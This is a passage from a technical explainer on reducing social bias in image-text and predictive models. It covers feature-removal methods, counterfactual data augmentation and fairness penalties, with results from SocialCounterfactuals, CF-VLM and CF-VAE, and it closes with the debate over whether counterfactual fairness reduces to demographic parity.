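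SANER, by Hirota and colleagues, trains a small additional layer that removes gender information only from text that doesn't mention gender. A search for "a doctor" becomes gender-neutral, while a search for "a female doctor" still works as the user intended. Training the layer requires no labels for the sensitive attribute. Bend-VLM adjusts each query separately, using labelled reference images. An and colleagues compiled the following gender skews for one version of CLIP, on the same scale as their other results.

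| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 |
| Text projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| DebiasLens on images | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| DebiasLens on text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| DebiasLens on both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

SANER did better than DebiasLens on occupations and activities, while DebiasLens applied to text had the lowest skew for adjectives. The ranking also depends on the model. In a larger version of CLIP, DebiasLens worked better on images than on text, where it increased the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.9.

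Image and text features for the same concept can have different directions, which is a reason to edit both encoders, but doing so does not always work better than editing one. With DebiasLens, editing both gave scores between those for editing each one alone. Bărbălau and colleagues combined Select-and-Project on images with Bend-VLM on queries, which reduced MaxSkew on the celebrity portraits to 0.115, compared with 0.180 for Bend-VLM alone. On FairFace the gain was small, from 0.117 to 0.100.

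#### Shifting a generator

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces gender bias by slightly shifting the text vector. For each profession, the method averages the autoencoder's features over biographies of men and over biographies of women, and takes the difference. It then decodes a small multiple of that difference and subtracts it from the text vector. Because it never replaces the vector with its reconstruction, it avoids the main problem with DebiasLens. The method improved the gender balance of images generated from neutral prompts in several versions of Stable Diffusion.

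A shift changes the balance of outputs but does not hide any information. If every nurse's biography receives the same shift, the difference between a man's vector and a woman's does not change. The method therefore suits an image generator that shows too few male nurses better than a hiring model that should ignore gender.

### Checks before relying on a removal

Switching off the chosen features should first be compared with switching off random ones, at the same strength and on the same queries. The random features should be about as active as the chosen ones, because many features in a sparse autoencoder are rarely active and switching those off usually changes nothing. Decoding the vector with no features switched off is another useful control, which measures the effect of the reconstruction alone. For a projection, the equivalent of the random-feature control is to remove a random direction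 along which the vectors vary by a similar amount. Several random draws are needed to tell whether a small advantage, such as 10.5 against 10.6, is more than chance.

The next step is to train a new nonlinear probe on the edited vectors, since a linear probe, or a classifier that took part in the training, can miss remaining information. The probe should also receive all of the final model's inputs. In the salary example, removing gender from the portrait vector offers little protection if the biography still contains "she". If the probe succeeds, how much that matters depends on how the vectors will be used. If the rest of the model stays fixed, it may not use the remaining information, and the assessor can test this with the edited portraits from the earlier audit. If other teams will train new predictors on the vectors, they should assume that those predictors will detect it.

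The assessor should also measure the other sensitive attributes before and after the edit. In the DebiasLens results, race skew was 63.0 after switching off age features, compared with 57.6 after switching off random features. Switching off age features also lowered gender skew more than switching off gender features did, perhaps because 40% of the 25 age features responded mainly to one gender. The assessor should measure combinations such as older women separately, because average results can improve for women and for older people while getting worse for older women.

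Finally, evaluations must report accuracy on the actual task, separately for each group. A general test such as ImageNette can reveal severe damage, but it doesn't show whether a salary model can still distinguish a head of surgery from a recent graduate. Methods are easiest to compare when their strengths are adjusted so that they all lose the same amount of accuracy. Otherwise, a method may look fairest only because it destroyed the most information.

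## Reducing bias by training on counterfactual inputs

A team can reduce bias by training the model on the same kind of matched inputs that revealed the bias, instead of editing the model's internal vectors. It can add counterfactual inputs to the training data or penalise the model whenever its outputs for two matched inputs differ.

### Extra examples or an extra penalty

Counterfactual data augmentation adds an edited copy of each training example, usually with the same correct answer. Suppose the training data for the salary model include a man who earns \$100,000 and a woman who earns \$90,000, both with the same gender-neutral biography. Augmentation adds a female version of the man's portrait at \$100,000 and a male version of the woman's at \$90,000, so each gender now appears with both salaries. Unless the model memorises the individual photographs, it minimises its squared error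 by predicting \$95,000 for a portrait of either gender.

The penalty compares the outputs directly. Let $f(x_i)$ be the prediction for input $i$, $x_i'$ the counterfactual version of that input and $y_i$ the correct answer. The loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Here is one training step for a single pair, in thousands of dollars. The correct salary is 98, and the model predicts 100 for the man's portrait and 90 for the edited one. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is $4+50=54$. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the two predictions as numbers that training can adjust separately:

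1. The slope of the loss with respect to the first prediction is $2(100-98)+2(0.5)(100-90)=14$.
2. The slope with respect to the second is $-2(0.5)(100-90)=-10$.
3. A step of size 0.1 against the slopes gives $100-1.4=98.6$ and $90+1=91$.

The gap shrinks from 10 to 7.6 and the loss falls to 29.24. A real training step changes the network's parameters, which affect both predictions and those for everyone else.

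The penalty doesn't require a correct answer for the edited input, so a team can also apply it to unlabelled pairs. It also captures effects that group averages hide. If changing the face raises one applicant's recommended salary by 10 and lowers another's by 10, the average gap is zero, but each pair adds $100\lambda$ to the sum. The penalty can't train a useful model on its own, because a model that recommends the same salary to everyone incurs no penalty.

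### Fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals

Howard and colleagues used their generated images for training as well as for auditing. They fine-tuned, or further trained, three image-search models: CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA. For each pair of attribute types, they kept a fifth of the occupations for testing and trained on the images and captions for the rest. This method augments the training data without adding a penalty on differences. Every combination of attributes appears equally often with an occupation, so the word "doctor", for example, should stop predicting any particular combination.

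The table gives the average MaxSkew on the held-out occupations, before and after training.

| Attributes | CLIP | ALIP | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 1.40 → 1.16 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 1.28 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
| Physical characteristics and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.55 → 1.13 | 1.12 → 0.97 |

Skew fell in all nine cases, even though the models had not trained on the test occupations. For race and gender, CLIP's skew started at the level of a random draw and ended below it. That would happen if the trained model gave nearly the same score to all the images in a matched set, because those images, one from each group, would then enter the search results together.

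The improvement carried over to real photographs, though those tests covered only single attributes, not combinations. On VisoGender, a set of 690 photographs of people at work, CLIP's skew fell from 0.269 to 0.219, a 19% reduction, although the paper's text gives 15%. If both genders are equally common in the dataset, these scores mean that the overrepresented gender made up 65% of the results before and 62% after. On PATA, which has 4,934 photographs and covers race, age and gender, skew fell from 0.323 to 0.283, a 12% reduction.

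Training also reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects, from 59.25% to 55.38% on ImageNet and from 83.43% to 79.72% on Caltech256. In searches on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the right caption came first more often after training (69.2%, up from 67.1%), but the right image came first less often (67.3%, down from 69.4%). Howard and colleagues call the losses minor and suggest that mixing in real data might reduce them. They compared the model before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from matching the images. Fine-tuning on the same number of generated portraits that don't form matched sets would be a useful control.

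### Giving neglected combinations more weight

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* that a balanced data set is not enough to correct a model that is already biased. They compare this to neutralising acidic water, which requires adding an alkali rather than plain water. They therefore give extra weight to the people a model tends to overlook, such as male nurses.

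Their measure of bias is the logarithm used in MaxSkew, applied to labels instead of search results: a group's share of the images that the model gives a label, divided by its share of the images that really have that label. Suppose that half the nurses in the images are women, but women make up 75% of the people the model labels as nurses. The skew is $\ln1.5=0.41$ for women and $\ln0.5=-0.69$ for men. The method uses these values in two ways:

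- It multiplies each example's loss by $e^{-\text{Skew}}$, which is 0.67 for the female nurses and 2 for the male ones.
- It resamples the data before each pass. With the published settings, it keeps each female nurse with probability $1/(1+0.41)$, or 71%, and includes every second male nurse twice.

Together, these changes give an image of a male nurse about 6.3 times the influence of an image of a female nurse. Each image has a gender, a race and an age label, and the method uses whichever is most skewed in either direction. The method does not penalize differences between matched images.

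Cheng and colleagues used SocialCounterfactuals to train four models that answer questions about images, then tested them on FairFace, which contains real photographs. The table shows the skew of the most under-represented group, averaged over labels. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reweighting and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.78 | −0.86 |
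| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −1.79 | −0.85 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.63 | −1.82 | −0.92 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.07 |

For LLaVA-7B, the most neglected group typically rose from about 6% of its proper share to 42%. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images made Qwen-VL slightly worse on this measure, which supports the argument for reweighting, but Bunny hardly changed under either method. Reweighting or resampling alone achieved most of the improvement. Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most about half a point, and one of Qwen-VL's rose by 1.45 points.

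The FairFace result needs careful interpretation because the dataset's photographs have no occupation labels. The test therefore measures how evenly a model spreads its guesses across groups, not whether it correctly recognises a male nurse. The training also targets the statistic that the test reports.

Cheng and colleagues also built their own training set, CMSC, with about 60,000 generated images. It covers 18 concepts, including "compassionate", "weapon", "earning money" and "bad student", while SocialCounterfactuals covers only occupations. With ordinary fine-tuning, LLaVA-13B's skew on FairFace was −1.31 after training on CMSC, compared with −1.79 after training on SocialCounterfactuals. Only the race versions of an image are closely matched, because the pipeline generates separate base images for each gender and age.

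### When the edit should change the answer

Models can also train on edits that should change their output. *CF-VLM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this to help models detect small visual differences and changes in cause and effect, such as a player missing a ball instead of hitting it. It does not target social bias.

The method scores how well an image $I$ fits a text $T$ with a similarity $S(I,T)$. Alongside the usual contrastive loss, it uses

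$$\max\big(0,\ S(I_{edit},T)-S(I,T)+0.30\big)$$

where $I_{edit}$ is whichever edited image best fits the original text. If "a man holding a racket" has a similarity of 0.60 with the original photograph and 0.45 with a version that shows a woman, the loss is 0.15. Training continues until the gap reaches 0.30. A fairness penalty on the same pair would push the two scores together. The two aims are compatible only if the caption decides which one applies: the model should distinguish the images when the text says "man" and treat them alike when it says "tennis player".

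Another loss could even create social bias. It requires the original image and caption to score at least 0.25 higher than an edited image with an equally accurate edited caption. If the original shows a male doctor and the edit shows a female doctor, the model learns to score the correct description of the woman lower. In web photographs where most doctors are men, this would systematically favour men. This is an inference from the formula, and the main experiments do not test it.

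The method did well on those. The first two benchmarks in the table mainly test models on altered captions, and the last replaces objects, attributes or relations in the captions. Scores are percentages.

| Model and training | ConMe | ARO | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 49.7 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, CF-VLM | 59.1 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
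| Qwen-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen-VL, CF-VLM | 87.6 | 93.2 | 90.6 |

For CLIP, editing only the texts gave 55.9% on ConMe and editing only the images gave 56.1%, so most of the gain required editing both. On POPE, the hallucination test, CF-VLM improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The CLIP version's ImageNet accuracy was 8.83%, which Zhang and colleagues present as an improvement on their baselines. Howard and colleagues measured 59.25% for the CLIP model they started from, so CF-VLM's version either began much weaker or lost a great deal of general ability.

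### What edited examples fail to teach

A model trained on CF-VLM's data could also learn to detect generated images rather than what the edits changed. The original images are photographs, while a diffusion model produces all the edited ones, so the model could lower both counterfactual losses by giving every generated image a lower score, whatever the edit changed. The gains on altered captions suggest that it learned more than this, but it may still have learned this in part. Passing the originals through the generator too, as in an audit, would help, unless the generator draws some groups differently from others, for example by giving one group smoother skin.

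Training also covers only the edits that somebody made. Suppose that men earn 100 and women 90 in the training data, and that both the portrait and the pronouns in the biography show gender. The team adds copies with edited faces and leaves the pronouns alone:

| Face | Pronoun | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Man | he | 100 |
| Woman | she | 90 |
| Woman (edited) | he | 100 |
| Man (edited) | she | 90 |

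The model can now fit the data perfectly by ignoring the face and subtracting 10 for "she". It passes every test with edited faces, but women still receive \$10,000 less. Penalizing differences only on edited faces would have the same result.

Joshi and He study this limit for text in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) and argue that a narrow range of edits can keep a model from learning useful features that weren't edited. Cheng and colleagues' results also depend on which concepts the training covers. LLaVA-7B's highest skew on education fell from 3.98 to 2.44 after training on education concepts, but only to 3.18 after training on personality concepts.

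Other work on text questions whether counterfactual examples are better than ordinary ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding counterfactual examples helped no more than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and it sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on human-written counterfactuals gave the best results on human-written tests, possibly because the two resemble each other. The same could happen when one image generator produces both the training and test images.

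The evidence is more favourable for images with captions. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) found that adding 20,892 generated examples to the training data improved performance on ordinary photographs from the original data set, whereas earlier studies had found that performance on such data fell. Keeping only the generated examples that people had judged correct gave similar results on other data sets. This helps anyone who can't check every image, but it is unclear whether the accuracy of the edits mattered much.

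### Combining a separated representation with causal knowledge

Editing a face leaves the rest of an application unchanged, including features that gender may have affected, such as gaps in paid work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, try to address these features by combining the two tools. Their model, CF-VAE, is a variational autoencoder for tabular data that encodes the sensitive attributes $A$ as $Z_a$ and all other features $X$ as $Z_x$. It predicts only from a version of $Z_x$ that should contain no effect of $A$.

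The causal part concerns the relationships among the remaining concepts. In one of the paper's examples, intelligence affects career, and both affect salary. A matrix $C$ lists such links, and the model computes

$$Z_x'=(I-C^T)^{-1}Z_x$$

If the link from intelligence to career has a weight of 0.5 and their independent parts are 2 and 1, then intelligence is 2 and career is $0.5\times2+1=2$. Before this step, one penalty makes the entries of $Z_x$ independent of one another. Another penalty makes $Z_a$ and $Z_x'$ orthogonal, but orthogonality does not guarantee independence, as the career-stage example showed.

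Someone has to specify which attributes are sensitive, how many concepts there are, which concepts affect which, and how strongly. Xu and colleagues consider this easier than drawing a graph of every feature, because experts need to agree only on the concepts. Their proof also assumes that no feature in $X$ causes a sensitive attribute and that the model learns the representation perfectly.

The encoder for $Z_x$ may be unable to learn perfectly, because it receives only $X$ in the published equations. In the earlier example, where the gap in paid work is $x=3g+u$, a gap of 3.5 years could belong to a woman with $u=0.5$ or a man with $u=3.5$. An encoder given only the gap can't distinguish these two cases, so it can't recover $u$, the part of the gap that gender did not cause.

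The main tests used records of 21,790 law students and census records of 45,222 adults. Xu and colleagues measured fairness by reversing the sensitive attributes and checking how much each prediction changed. The penalty on differences uses the same comparison, but here it is only a test. The figures below are for linear and logistic regression. FFVAE is an earlier autoencoder for fair representations.

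| Method | Law school: error | Law school: change | Income: accuracy | Income: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.865 | 0.660 | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| FFVAE | 0.933 | 0.032 | 78.5% | 6.2% |
| CF-VAE | 0.931 | 0.013 | 80.1% | 3.1% |

CF-VAE did best among the fair methods, and on income it lost almost no accuracy. But the test reverses only the sensitive attributes and leaves grades, test scores and occupation unchanged. A predictor that never received race or gender would pass it perfectly, even if it relied on features that race and gender affect, so the results are weak evidence of counterfactual fairness. In the law school test, the two concepts have no causal link, so $C$ is zero, the causal step has no effect, and any improvement came from another part of the model. On simulated data, adding the causal step and the independence penalty together improved both accuracy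 and fairness.

Applying this to portraits and biographies is harder than applying it to tables, whose columns are already labeled with concepts such as "occupation". Individual pixels and words have no such labels, so the model would first have to find the concepts, under the conditions that make them identifiable, and people would have to name them before drawing the graph. The graph would also have to cover both modalities, since one cause can affect both a person's clothing and their account of their career. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' causal image models handle part of this problem, but they need labels for every attribute in the graph.

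### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that demographic parity, a much simpler requirement, gives the same result as counterfactual fairness. If they are right, the causal modeling described above is unnecessary. Silva (2024), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that only half of the argument works, and only in simple cases.

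They agree on one direction, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the background factors $u$ are independent of the sensitive attribute. If changing a person's attribute never changes the distribution of their prediction, and $u$ has the same distribution in every group, then predictions also have the same distribution in every group. Kusner and colleagues described a case of this in their original paper. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for the Berkeley admissions example without confounding (hidden common causes). Under these conditions, a difference between groups in the distribution of predictions shows that a predictor is not counterfactually fair.

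The implication can fail when the independence does not hold, as in the earlier example with four applicants, where the women had smaller values of $u$. It can also fail when a predictor uses something that influences the sensitive attribute. For instance, the region where people grow up may affect their religion. Counterfactual fairness with respect to religion permits a predictor to use region, so its predictions may differ between religious groups.

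The dispute is about the reverse direction, whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, call its output $u$, and define a new predictor that returns $u$. By definition, changing the attribute does not change $u$, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in that causal model. Silva objects that naming a number $u$ doesn't make it a real cause of anything about the person.

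In both of the earlier causal models of smiling, a predictor that returns the breadth of a person's smile satisfies demographic parity, because smiles have the same distribution in each group. The predictor is counterfactually fair in model A, where gender does not affect the smile, but not in model B, where it does.

Silva's own counterexample uses normal distributions. Let $X_0$ be a person's score as a man and $X_1$ the same person's score as a woman, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Returning the score satisfies demographic parity for any $\rho$. For a man who scores 1.5, the score he would have had as a woman has mean $1.5\rho$ and variance $1-\rho^2$:

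| $\rho$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if $\rho=1$. Neither surveys nor experiments can determine the value of $\rho$, just as they cannot determine which of the two models of smiling is right.

The argument therefore depends on an assumption about how a person's actual and counterfactual features are related. If a single background factor determines both, and people keep their rank within the group, then equalising the groups by rank also treats each person the same as their counterfactual self. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they choose the causal model themselves, and their theorem holds given that choice. But it shows only that the predictor would be fair under some causal model. Silva's argument is stronger, because whether the predictor treats actual people fairly depends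 on the causal model that is true of them.

One of Rosenblatt and Witter's simple methods finds each student's percentile within their own group and assigns the score at that percentile among all students. In their experiments on the law school data, this method satisfied demographic parity with an error of 0.921. A method based on an explicit causal model also satisfied demographic parity, with an error of 0.936, but it ranked students within the same group very differently. Choosing between those rankings requires a causal assumption that can't be tested with the data.

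### When the attribute should affect the answer

Both training procedures assume that the correct answer stays the same when the sensitive attribute changes, which is sometimes false in medicine. Under common thresholds, 12.5 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. The correct outputs are 1 and 0, but with a penalty of $\lambda=2$ on differences between the predictions, 0.6 and 0.4 minimize the training loss. The model becomes less certain about both patients without becoming more accurate. Augmentation that copies the man's diagnosis to the woman's record would do similar harm by adding wrong labels.

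In other cases, the attribute affects the outcome because people treat the group unfairly. Silva gives the example of a business owner who applies for a loan and whose customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. This prejudice raises the owner's risk of default, so a counterfactually fair predictor may approve a loan that leaves the owner in debt. An accurate predictor would refuse the loan, adding to the owner's disadvantage.

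Silva suggests using the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and the counterfactually fair one to rank the rest. He also proposes changing who pays when a loan fails, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.
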